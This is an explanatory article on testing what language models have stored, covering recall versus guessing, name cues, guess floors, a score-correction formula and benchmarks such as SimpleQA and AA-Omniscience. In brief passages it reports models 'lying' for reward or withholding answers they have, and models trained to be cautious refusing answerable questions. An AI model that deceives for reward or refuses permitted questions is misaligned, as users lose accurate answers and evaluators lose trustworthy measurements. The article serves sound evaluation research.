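# Testing what a language model knows: questions that only stored knowledge can answer

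## What a knowledge test is meant to measure

A large language model is a program trained to predict text. During training, it stores many facts in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. These facts are the model's *parametric knowledge*. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from facts the model gets while it is working, either from the text in front of it or from outside sources such as a search engine. A test of stored knowledge must rule out both sources, usually by asking *closed-book questions*, which the model must answer without documents, search or other tools.

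Marking the answer is the easy part. Working out what it shows about the model is harder, even for a question as simple as "In which country was Astrid Lindgren born?" Lindgren, who wrote the Pippi Longstocking books, was born in Sweden. Suppose a model answers "Sweden". It may have stored exactly that fact and produced it. It may have stored something else, say that she was born near Vimmerby, and combined it with the fact that Vimmerby is a Swedish town. It may have nothing on Lindgren at all and have gone by her name, which looks Swedish. Or it picked a European country and was lucky. (The example comes from Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, who built test sets to separate recall from guessing of this kind.)

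Now suppose the model wrongly answers "Denmark". It may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but fail to recall it when asked this particular question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can name the Boardwalk club as the place where the band Oasis played its first gig, yet fails when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The model may also have learned a false claim from its training text, or it may have the right answer available and give another. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) lists "lying" in pursuit of a reward as a separate source of false output.

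An answer of "I don't know" leaves much the same doubt as a wrong answer. The model may lack the fact, may store it but fail to retrieve it, or may be able to give it but hold back because its makers trained it to be cautious. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback refused answerable questions and also answered unanswerable ones with confidence.

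| What the tester sees | What may have caused it |
|---|---|
| "Sweden" (right) | The model recalled the stored fact; inferred it from other facts; followed a cue such as the name; or got lucky |
| "Denmark" (wrong) | The fact is missing and the model invented an answer; the fact is stored but did not come out; the model learned a false claim; or it withheld the right answer |
| "I don't know" | The fact is missing; it is stored but did not come out; or the model withheld it |

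### The vocabulary

A fact is *encoded* if it is stored in the weights, whether or not a given question brings it out. A model that gets the Oasis fact right in only one direction has still encoded it. *Recall* means producing an encoded fact in answer to a question, as when a model answers "Sweden" because it has stored that birthplace. *Inference* means reaching an answer from other facts, rules or regularities without having stored that answer, as when a model works out "Sweden" from Vimmerby.

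Testers can't look up a fact directly in a model's weights, so they need a working definition of "encoded". Calderon and colleagues give the model the passage in which the fact originally appeared, cut off just before the answer, and ask for the missing piece either as a continuation or as a question. If most gradable attempts succeed in either format, they count the fact as encoded. They count it as *known* only if the model also passes four differently worded questions, two that ask about the fact in one direction and two in reverse. Success in one format is enough to show that something is stored, but someone who knows a fact should still be able to recall it when the question is reversed.

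*Thinking* is text that a model generates for itself before its final answer, such as a list of what it recalls about Lindgren's childhood. Calderon and colleagues turn thinking off when they test for encoding, because a model that thinks may work out a fact it never stored.

A *cue* is something in the question that helps a model guess the right answer without knowing the fact, such as a Swedish-sounding name in a question about a writer's birthplace. The *guess floor* is the share of questions a model would get right from cues and common answers alone. If 30 of the 100 writers on a birthplace test were born in the United States, a model that always answers "the United States" scores 30%. Names that hint at a country raise the floor further.

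*Popularity* is how well known the subject of a question is. Testers usually estimate it from page views or mentions in a body of text. Astrid Lindgren has much higher popularity than a village poet with a two-line encyclopedia entry. An *unknown item* is a question whose answer the model cannot have stored, or has been shown not to recall, such as one about the birthplace of a novelist the tester made up. A *chain* is a question that passes through several facts in turn, each called a *link*. "What is the capital of the country where Astrid Lindgren was born?" has two links, from Lindgren to Sweden and from Sweden to Stockholm.

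*Abstention* means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, whether by saying "I don't know" or in some other way. The *knowledge boundary* separates the facts a model can produce under stated test conditions from those it cannot. A model might give Lindgren's country of birth with thinking on or off, but her grandmother's only with thinking on, so a boundary reported without its conditions means little.

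A *hallucination rate*, a benchmark's measure of wrong or unsupported answers, also depends on the denominator. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30, its rate is 10 percent of all questions, about 14 percent of the questions it attempted, or 25 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Benchmarks use different denominators, so a rate is of little use unless its denominator is given.

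### Confabulation, learned falsehoods and honest guesses

*Confabulation*, the hardest of these terms to use consistently, means a specific answer given as fact that rests on neither a stored fact nor a sound inference, even if it happens to be right. A model with nothing stored about Lindgren that flatly answers "Sweden" because of her name has confabulated just as much as one that answers "Denmark", since a name justifies only a guess. The lucky answer is arguably more harmful because it leads people to trust the next answer when they shouldn't.

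Some papers define "confabulation" more narrowly, and their definitions conflict. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one, under identical instructions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a confident error that persists under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting tried. If any of those produces the right answer, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib error is therefore a confabulation under the first definition and a semantic illusion under the second, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

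Repeating a false claim learned from training text is a different failure. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such claims "imitative falsehoods" and contains 817 questions written to elicit them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. It also said that cracking your knuckles a lot could lead to arthritis. Here the model is probably recalling something false. Asking again sometimes helps distinguish a learned falsehood from an invented detail, because the falsehood tends to stay the same while the invention often changes. But a strong cue can lead a model to the same invention every time, and Kim and colleagues' test would count a firmly learned superstition as a confabulation, since no rewording recovers the truth.

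A guess marked as a guess is not confabulation either. The reply "I'm not sure, but the name sounds Swedish, so perhaps Sweden" is based on a cue and makes that clear to the user. Kim and colleagues class both such replies and "I don't know" as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination. But when they audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences, they found that only 35 percent defined the word as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so. In a knowledge test, it also helps to separate hedged guesses from abstentions, because a hedged guess contains an answer that can be right or wrong.

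### From fill-in-the-blank tests to closed-book questions

Early work on language models as stores of facts used fill-in-the-blank sentences. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned database entries into sentences with a word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___", and had several models rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap correctly. The best model was BERT-large, a Google model trained on this kind of gap-filling. On the largest set of facts, which covered 41 relations such as birthplace and official language, it ranked the right word first 32.3 percent of the time. The researchers called their scores a lower bound on what the models knew, since another wording might have brought out more. They also conceded that BERT might not have done well "for the right reasons".

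Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, moved to ordinary questions and coined the term "closed-book question answering", after exams that students must take from memory. They took T5, another Google model, and trained it further on question-and-answer pairs, without the documents that normally came with the questions. Larger versions scored higher. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the version with 220 million parameters scored 29.1 percent and the one with 11 billion scored 50.1 percent. Roberts and colleagues noticed that the model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". They also found that, of 150 answers marked wrong on another question set, only 62 percent were real errors.

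Both groups reported accuracy, which counts every right answer equally, however the model reached it. A score is a lower bound on knowledge only if the right answers come from knowledge, and many of these probably did not. Petroni and colleagues reported that a baseline always giving the most common answers for each relation scored 22.0 percent, while BERT-large scored 32.3 percent on the same facts.

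Names did some of the work as well. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, imagined a quiz contestant who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, then says Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. BERT gave those same two answers. When they deleted the questions with overly helpful names, the smaller BERT fell from 29.2 percent to 20.2 and the larger from 30.6 to 23.0. (The drop is not a clean count of guesses, since BERT may have stored some of the deleted facts too.)

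*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of common answers with a new set of questions on the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation came up equally often. BERT-large's score dropped from 30.4 percent to 16.5. Its five most frequent answers per relation still made up 52 percent of its replies, although the five most common true answers now covered under 8 percent of the questions. Some of the drop may reflect harder facts, because evening out the answers brings in rarer ones. It is more difficult to explain away the result for the relation "work location", where the sentence "x used to work in y" scored 11 percent and "x was born in y" scored 40. The second sentence described the wrong relation, but the answers it prompted happened to match the answer key more often.

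T5's closed-book scores had a similar weakness. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, compared the test questions with the question-and-answer pairs used for the further training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the 11-billion-parameter model scored 36.6 percent overall. It scored 77.2 percent on questions that reworded a training question, and 9.4 percent on questions whose answers did not appear in the training pairs. Rarer answers explain part of that gap, but the overall score still averages over very different abilities.

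### Who needs to know the cause

Developers need to know whether a model lacks a fact or fails to recall it so that they can choose a repair. Calderon and colleagues argue that a missing fact calls for a larger model or more training data, whereas a stored fact that the model fails to recall calls for changes after the main training. They find that such recall failures are common even in frontier models. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested one simple repair on both kinds of error. They sampled three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters six times per question, and counted a model as knowing a fact if all six answers were right and as ignorant of it if none was. Then they used altered prompts, some quite mild, to cause errors on facts the models knew. Adding an instruction to be entirely factual and precise fixed between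 9 and 51 percent of those errors, depending on the model and setting, but never more than 3.2 percent of the errors from ignorance. They left out questions that a model got right only some of the time, so the contrast is larger than a developer would see in practice. Still, a team that cannot tell the two kinds of error apart may pay for a search system when a better prompt would have been enough, or keep rewording prompts for facts the model never had.

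Users usually see one answer, with no answer key, and have to decide whether to trust it. If a model guesses correctly from a person's name, that doesn't show how it will do with the next person, whose name may mislead. A model protects users by marking its guesses as guesses and abstaining when it has no information. Şenol and colleagues compare a model that admits it has no reliable information about a drug interaction with one that invents a dose. If the grader counts both replies as not correct, the two models get the same score.

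Evaluators who want to judge whether a model knows its limits also need evidence of what it knows, because they can credit an "I don't know" only if they have reason to think the model did not know. Lin and colleagues counted every "I don't know" as truthful, even when the model in some sense knew the answer. A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would have been perfectly truthful by their measure, so they scored informativeness separately. Şenol and colleagues built 3,000 questions that models cannot answer, or should not be able to, and one of their scores is the share on which a model abstains or hedges. A quarter of the questions are about true but very obscure facts, which they expected models to have trouble recalling, though they could not guarantee it. A model that has stored one of these facts gets a lower score on this measure for stating it correctly.

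## Choosing facts that cannot be worked out

A right answer is good evidence of recall only if the model is unlikely to have reached it another way, which makes the choice of facts important. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes the ideal fact as an entity, an attribute and a value that nobody can derive, compute or infer from other facts or from regularities in language. Li calls such facts *incompressible* because a model must store each one. One example is the starting year of Hackergame, a hacking contest that a Linux group runs at Li's university. The contest began in 2014, and nobody could work out that year from general knowledge.

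A model could work out even this answer, because the contest is annual and a model that had stored "the tenth contest took place in 2023" could count back to 2014. Whether a fact is incompressible depends on what else the model has stored, which the tester can't see. Li accepts that no fact meets the definition perfectly and tries to keep the guessable part of each answer small.

### Arbitrary facts

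In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) use the difference between arbitrary and systematic facts to explain why models make things up. Their arbitrary example is a sentence about where someone named Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, and why. A model cannot work out from any rule whether that sentence is true. That 572 is smaller than 120,523 is a systematic fact, because a model that has learned how numbers work can tell this without having seen the two compared.

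The main result of "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" is that a calibrated model must invent arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. Calibrated roughly means that the model produces each kind of claim about as often as real text does. The argument uses an old statistical estimate that if many items in a sample turned up only once, many others probably did not turn up at all. The model has no information about those missing facts, but it has learned to write the kind of sentence that states them.

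Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and to models that can say "I don't know". They also defined an arbitrary fact more strictly: the correct answer is drawn at random from a set of equally likely answers, and the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. Birthdays nearly fit this definition, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has had only that training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training can change this, for instance by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though Kalai was born in autumn.

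Few real facts are so free of patterns. *Innovation* (2026) explains that Kalai and Vempala also allow a looser condition, under which an unseen claim may be more likely than average to be true, but only by a limited factor. A person's nationality may not meet even this condition, because a Swedish-looking name makes "Sweden" far more likely than "Peru". Someone guessing from the name can't deduce the nationality for certain but will often be right.

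The theory also distinguishes arbitrariness, which makes a fact hard to guess, from repetition, which gives a model a chance to learn it. A test question needs a fact with both. Titles of research articles are arbitrary, but most appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The sandwich is arbitrary too, but a question about it would mostly test whether the model had seen one particular sentence.

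### How much an answer can prove

Testers can measure how hard an answer is to guess. If there are N equally likely answers, the right one carries log₂ N *bits* of information, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question. A birthday carries about 8.5 bits. Li assumes that a founding year falls in a range of roughly 500 years, from 1500 to 2025, which gives about 9 bits. A model guessing at random would get ten out of twenty yes-or-no questions right on average, but only 0.04 out of twenty founding years.

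Real answers are seldom equally likely, and an answer with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. If 60 percent of the people in a test are American, "American" carries only 0.74 bits, while a nationality held by one person in a hundred carries 6.6. If the question narrows a football club's founding to a 30-year period, the founding year carries about 5 bits instead of 9.

The important measure is how many bits of uncertainty about the answer remain after the model has used everything in the question and everything else it knows. A long list of possible answers does little by itself to guarantee that the model can't work out the right one.

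### Where answers leak

A model can answer some questions by applying a rule instead of recalling the answer. Li removed questions that a model could answer using the naming system for chemical elements, arithmetic on years or alphabetical order. A question about how old someone was in 1950 has the same problem if the model knows the birth year, because it can correctly infer the age without having stored it.

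Names give away answers more often, and sometimes they contain the whole answer. In 2019, Poerner and colleagues built two filters to remove such questions from Petroni and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank set. The first deleted every question whose answer appeared in the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This removed 12 percent of all questions and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. The second gave BERT each part of a person's name separately and asked in which language, city or country the name was common. If the right answer was among BERT's top three, the filter deleted the question. This removed 58 percent of the questions about native language and 56 percent of those about nationality.

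The cruder filter accounts for about seven of the nine points that the smaller BERT lost. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received a code for each subject, learned from Wikipedia, in place of the spelled-out name. Its score fell only from 29.1 percent to 28.2. The remaining questions were therefore about as hard as the full set for a model that couldn't read the names, so the smaller BERT probably didn't lose points simply because those questions were harder.

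Newer models can infer far more from a name. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini only people's names and asked it to choose among 99 nationalities. The test had similar numbers of each, so always giving the same nationality would have scored about 1 percent. GPT-4.1-mini scored between 71 and 78 percent with five ways of prompting and 62 percent with a sixth. A simple classifier that had learned letter patterns from other people's names scored 48 percent. The classifier had no facts about the people in the test, so its score came almost entirely from cues in their names. GPT-4.1-mini may have scored higher because it is better at using those cues, or because it recalled some of the people, who are real.

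A model can also do well by giving the most common answer for the type of question. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) labelled each of Petroni and colleagues' facts easy if any of three models got it right. These models lacked some or all of BERT's original training and had to rely largely on regularities in other facts of the same kind. The easy facts included 668 of the 977 about a person's native language, but only one of the 233 about which place a city is the capital of.

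Classifications differ on whether capitals are easy to guess. *Inside-Out* (2025) classed 7 of 24 types of fact as easy to guess, including occupation, country and capital. It counts capitals as easy because there are only about 200 of them, compared with billions of possible spouses. But a short list helps a guesser much less when each answer belongs to only one subject. No capital is correct for many countries in the way that "actor" or "politician" is correct for many people.

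Finally, a model can sometimes work out an answer from better-known facts. *Inside-Out* left out questions about a person's child, partly because answering them often draws on knowing the spouse and partly to save computing time. Li asked models for the research field of computer scientists but excluded people in machine learning, whose field a model could predict from the conferences that appear alongside their names. The other researchers' fields were guessable too, and a field such as computer security is much easier to guess than the title of a paper, so Li also required the model to name a paper, system, institution or co-author.

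Each question needs checking even when the type of fact is well chosen. *Inside-Out* kept four types because they were hard to guess and easy to grade: spouse, author, record label and manufacturer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) later used the same four. But for manufacturer, Poerner and colleagues found that the product's name contained the answer 81 percent of the time. *Inside-Out* could use this type only because the researchers first removed every question that contained its own answer.

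### PrISM: sorting recall from guesswork

Saynova and colleagues, the source of the Astrid Lindgren example, tried to do this sorting systematically. Their method, PrISM, collects examples of four situations in which a model completes a sentence. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and to two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Each model needs its own set of examples, because models differ in what they have stored and in the shortcuts they use.

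Three checks do the sorting. The first is whether the model is completing a fact at all, so that a question about a place gets a place and not a word like "the". The next is confidence. Saynova and colleagues called an answer confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the same question, and unconfident if it appeared for only one. The last check looks for shortcuts with three filters:

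- The overlap filter catches answers that appear in the subject's name.
- The name filter asks the model where the name is common and looks for the answer among its top ten replies.
- The prompt filter swaps the subject for "He", "She" or "It" and sees whether the same answer still comes up.

They also used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model was likely to have stored a fact.

| Situation | How they chose examples | Example from GPT-2 XL | Prompts for GPT-2 XL |
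|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modeling | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in the", continued with "singles" | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Real, little-known subject; unconfident answer | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in", continued with "Russia" (it was Berlin) | 3,282 |
| Heuristics recall | Invented subject; confident answer; one type of shortcut found | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of", continued with "Canada" | 8,352 |
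| Exact fact recall | Real, better-known subject; confident and correct answer; no shortcut found | "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", continued with "Japan" | 1,322 |

The 1,322 prompts in the last row cover only 191 different facts, which suggests that few candidates pass strict filtering. The larger version of Llama 2 had 601.

Saynova and colleagues then used causal tracing, in which researchers scramble the subject's name inside the model, restore the model's internal states one at a time, and see which ones bring the answer back. Earlier work had found these states in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, and had concluded that the model looks up facts there. In GPT-2 XL, Saynova and colleagues found this pattern clearly only for exact recall. For guesswork and generic sentences, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, and for shortcuts no single position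 stood out.

A mixture of 330 recall examples, 340 shortcuts and 330 guesses reproduced the earlier pattern, although the shortcuts and guesses, two thirds of the examples, did not show it by themselves. An average over correct-looking answers can therefore describe recall quite well without showing that most of the answers came from shortcuts or guesses.

A different technique gave a similar split. Blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt lowered the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer by up to 80 percent for recalled facts, 40 percent for guesses and 7 percent for generic sentences, but hardly at all for shortcuts. A small classifier trained to tell the four situations apart from the causal-tracing results was right 72 to 78 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance, and was worst at recognizing guesses.

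The mixing problem occurs in practice. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that researchers had used to study recall. They found a likely shortcut in 510 of them, more often in the wording than in the name. Only about 478 had a popular subject and no detected shortcut.

PrISM's categories don't isolate exactly what their names describe. All the shortcut examples have invented subjects, while the recall examples have fairly well-known ones, so some of the difference between them may come from how familiar the name is. The researchers also admit that the filters miss some cases. For example, Shibuya-kei, in the table's recall row, is a style of pop named after a district of Tokyo, but the name filter works only on people.

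In the most telling failures, GPT-2 XL answered confidently about invented subjects and the filters found no shortcut that explained the answer. There were 1,771 such answers. The model linked an invented Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy and an invented Roch Chagnon with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. Nobody can list every such association in advance, but the invented names exposed these cases without a list. This suggests measuring how well the model guesses without trying to identify each cue.

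### Measuring the guess floor

A tester can estimate the guess floor, the score a model would get without the facts, by running the same test in three altered forms:

1. Replace each name with an invented one of the same type, and mark the answer against the real subject's. If the model says "Sweden" for an invented Swedish-sounding writer who has taken Lindgren's place, that counts as a correct guess.
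2. Remove the name, asking "In which country was she born?" or "In which country was the writer born?"
3. Always give the commonest answer, with no model involved.

Invented names should suggest the same language and period as the originals, because fantasy names would remove the cue the tester wants to measure. They also shouldn't resemble a famous person's name, or the Schopenhauer problem returns. Saynova and colleagues checked their invented names against Wikidata, a public database of facts, but the check could detect only exact matches. An invented name for a museum or football club should keep the kind of institution and any place named in the original.

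Removing the name from a question shows how much the rest of the wording reveals about the answer. The most common answer should come from a separate sample of similar facts, because picking it from the test's own answer key slightly inflates the floor, which is the score a model could reach without knowing the facts. The three results will usually differ, and the highest is the safest to use. Suppose that on a test of writers' birthplaces, a model would score 30 percent by always giving the most common answer, 33 percent with the names removed, and 60 percent with invented names in their place. The floor is then 60 percent, because a model that knows none of the writers could still score that much from their names.

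### Correcting the score

Now suppose the model scores 70 percent on the real questions. Let c be the share it gets right, g the guess floor and k the share of facts it really recalls. Assume that it always answers correctly when it recalls the fact, and that on the rest it guesses and is right with probability g. Then

c = k + (1 − k)g

Subtracting g from both sides gives c − g = k(1 − g), and so

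k = (c − g) / (1 − g)

With c = 0.70 and g = 0.60, k is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25. Out of 100 questions, the model recalls 25 facts and guesses on the other 75, getting 45 of those right, so 45 of its 70 correct answers are guesses. Subtracting the floor from the score would give 10 percent, which is too low because the model would also have correctly guessed 15 of the 25 facts it recalls.

A high floor also makes the result much less certain, and correcting for it takes far more work than finding facts with a low floor. With 100 real questions and 100 invented ones, sampling error gives that 0.25 a 95 percent range of roughly −0.04 to 0.54, so the tester couldn't rule out that the model knew nothing. Narrowing the range to 0.09 either side would take about 1,000 of each. If the floor were 2 percent, a model that knew a quarter of the facts would score about 27 percent, and 100 questions would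 give the same precision.

The formula gives wrong results if the model abstains. A model that recalls 25 of 100 facts and answers "I don't know" to the rest has c = 0.25, and with g = 0.60 the formula gives −0.88 because it subtracts guesses the model never made. One remedy is to require an answer in both the real and the invented versions, for example with the instruction "Make your best guess even if you are unsure", which Kalai and colleagues use to describe ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Allowing abstention in both versions works only if the model abstains equally often on invented people and on real people it doesn't know, which there is little reason to expect.

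Partial knowledge causes the opposite error, so the formula overestimates k. A model may not have stored a writer's birthplace but may have stored that she wrote in Swedish and lived in Stockholm, which helps it guess. An invented writer has no such background, so the floor measured with invented writers is too low. If the background details raise the model's success on unknown facts from 60 to 80 percent, the model will score 85 percent overall, and the formula will put k at 0.63 when the true figure is still 0.25. Li concedes that some correct answers to even the most obscure questions are lucky or partly informed guesses.

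Using one floor for the whole test can also bias the estimate of k. The formula should use the success rate of guesses on facts the model does not know, but the invented names give the rate across all the facts. If the model mostly knows famous Americans, the writers it has to guess will come from a wider range of countries and be harder to guess than average. The true floor for them is then lower than g, so the formula underestimates k. Calculating k separately for each country or type of subject helps, if there are enough questions.

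The formula also can't identify which 25 answers the model recalled, so anyone who needs to judge individual answers still has to discard the guessable questions, as Poerner and colleagues did.

### Comparing types of fact

Questions with a low guess floor don't always have a low risk of inference, so the table rates the two separately. Ratings without a figure are judgments based on the evidence above, and testers should measure the floor for their own questions and model.

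| Type of fact | Guess floor | Risk of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date (day and month) | Very low: about 0.3 percent if all dates are equally likely | Low: few other facts bear on it |
| Founding year | Low: 0.2 percent across 500 equally likely years, but higher if the period is obvious | Moderate: anniversaries, numbered editions and the type of institution all narrow it |
| Nationality | High: GPT-4.1-mini reached 62 to 78 percent from names alone | High: birthplace, language and career all point to it |
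| Occupation | High: a few occupations cover many people | High: whatever made the person known usually reveals it |
| Award winner | Low if the answer is a person, higher if it is the award | Moderate: field, period and fame narrow the candidates |

The year in a birth date is easier to infer than the day. A model that knows when someone published a first novel can estimate the birth year to within a couple of decades, but it cannot work out the day from that. For awards, "Who won this prize in 1974?" is a better question than "Which prize did this physicist win?" because the first has a great many possible answers, while a model may answer the second by guessing "the Nobel Prize".

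Founding years also make guesses easier to detect. Li found that models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47 percent of the questions about years, against under 1 percent of those about capitals. Capitals are better known, which must explain some of the gap, but Li also points out that a model that does not abstain can always produce a plausible four-digit number. A guessed founding year will nearly always be wrong and be marked as such, while a guessed nationality will often be marked correct.

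## Writing questions with one answer and no clues

A fact that is hard to guess can still make a bad question. A model that has stored the fact loses the mark if the wording fits two people or the answer key is wrong, and a model that hasn't stored it may gain the mark if the wording hints at the answer. For example, John Smith, who led Britain's Labour Party from 1992 until he died in 1994, was born in Dalmally, a village in the west of Scotland. A tester's first draft of a question about this might read "Where was John Smith born?"

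### From fact to finished question

The draft question has no single answer, because thousands of people have been named John Smith. A model might answer for the one who helped found Jamestown, and the grader would mark a correctly recalled fact as an error.

"Where" also leaves the level of detail open. "Scotland" and "Dalmally" may both be true, but "Scotland" is far easier to guess. Asking "in which village" makes the required level of detail clear. Questions with numerical answers need to be just as specific. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke, which specifies the unit and asks for one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and "25" is graded only partially correct, which would be unfair if the question didn't say "to one decimal place".

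Even when the answer is fixed, as a birthplace is, the question's description of the person can go out of date. "The Labour leader John Smith" was clear enough in 1993, but a question written today should give the years he was leader. In other questions, the answer itself can change. Li found that Wikidata still placed the headquarters of Roku, a streaming company, in Los Gatos, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019. A model's training text probably contains both cities, so a reply that differs from the answer key may be outdated, more current than the key, or invented.

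The tester also has to check the source, and some kinds of database entry need much more checking than others. When Li checked little-known Wikidata entries against other web sources, about 95 percent of founding years passed, but only 75 percent of founders, 50 percent of screenwriters and 25 percent of headquarters did. Some entries for a sculpture's creator named the foundry that cast the bronze. Two accurate sources can also give different answers to a vague question. There was teaching at Oxford by 1096, but the university received a royal charter in 1248, so a tester who asks "When was Oxford founded?" needs to specify which event counts as the founding.

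Removing clues is the hardest requirement to meet, because anything that identifies a person also says something about them.

| Draft | Result |
|---|---|
| "Where was John Smith born?" | Fits many people and accepts several levels of detail |
| "In which country was the Scottish politician John Smith born?" | Identifies him but all but gives the answer |
| "In which village was John Smith, leader of Britain's Labour Party from 1992 to 1994, born?" | Identifies him and still leaves thousands of villages |

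The last version does suggest that he was born in Britain. This matters little when the answer is a village, but it would spoil a question that asked for the country. The tester therefore has to choose identifying details with the answer in mind.

Li tried to automate this choice. He required each question built from Wikidata to include an identifying detail, such as a year or country, from a different database field than the answer. "In what year was Putnam founded?" had failed because Putnam could be a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. In "Who painted the 1522 painting 'The Virgin of Carmel'?", the date identifies one painting without naming the artist. But a detail from another field can still be a clue, since 1522 rules out every painter who wasn't working then.

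After this change, about 30 percent of the candidates for the hardest level were too easy for it. The added detail may have helped the models recall facts they already stored, by making clear which Putnam or which painting the question meant, or it may have helped them guess. Either would raise the score, so the tester needs to measure the guess floor again with the added detail.

### SimpleQA: questions written by people

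SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is the best-known attempt to apply such rules at scale. Wei, Karina and colleagues described it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It contains 4,326 short questions written by human trainers. The trainers had to word each question so that it had one answer ("which city" instead of "where"), choose questions whose answers would not change, and supply a web page as evidence. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the two agreed.

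The researchers also wanted hard questions, so at least one of four answers to each one from OpenAI's models had to be wrong. As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the answer key 94.4 percent of the time. After examining the mismatches, the researchers estimated that about 3 percent of the questions had a wrong or disputable answer.

Agreement between two people is weaker evidence if both found the same web page. It also doesn't keep the set balanced, because a trainer who finds a productive subject can write dozens of similar questions about it. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google addressed both problems in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of 1,000 questions drawn from the original SimpleQA. They removed near-duplicates, evened out the topics, compared conflicting sources and corrected wrong answers. They also gave many numerical answers an acceptable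 range, so that reasonable rounding would not count as an error.

SimpleQA is no longer very useful for testing the best models. Li lists it among the benchmarks on which these models are approaching the maximum score.

### AA-Omniscience: questions written by a model

Writing questions by hand is slow, so the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis used a model for most of the work. Its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 reads an authoritative source, such as official software documentation, and writes questions about facts stated in it. The system then removes questions that are too similar, too easy or ambiguous, or rewrites them if they can be fixed, and people review the results.

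Starting from a source matters because a model cannot reliably write questions harder than its own knowledge allows. Li also asked GPT-5 to write some questions from memory at different levels of difficulty, but about 82 percent of them fell into the two easiest of seven levels.

Another problem is that a question written from a source may make sense only to someone with the page open. In examples from Jackson and colleagues, the system changed "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" to "What JavaScript error type is thrown when using the delete operator on super.prop?" It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the question tested knowledge of the page instead of the subject. It also made "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" more specific by adding that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020. The added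 details identify the case much better, but the court and year are also clues that could help the model recall the answer.

Jackson and colleagues warn that the wording of the questions may suit models from the same family as GPT-5, which wrote, filtered and revised them all. They suggest using several models to write future questions.

The test also had to become harder as models improved. Version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October, dropped *saturated* questions, which nearly all strong models now answer correctly. Such questions cost money to run and don't help distinguish the models. The company also added new questions, repaired ambiguous or faulty ones, and removed the 600 it had published with the first version. According to Artificial Analysis, the new version has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Most models score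 lower on the new version only because the questions changed.

Dropping the easy questions also makes the benchmark a sample of what current models find hard, rather than of what an expert might ask. A model that gets half of it right may therefore know far more than half of the facts in those 42 topics.

### Free answers and multiple choice

All of these tests ask the model to write its own answer. Multiple choice is easier to grade, since nobody has to decide whether "25" is close enough to 24.8. But it tests recognition, so a model that couldn't produce the name "Dalmally" may still pick it from a list because it has seen the name near "John Smith".

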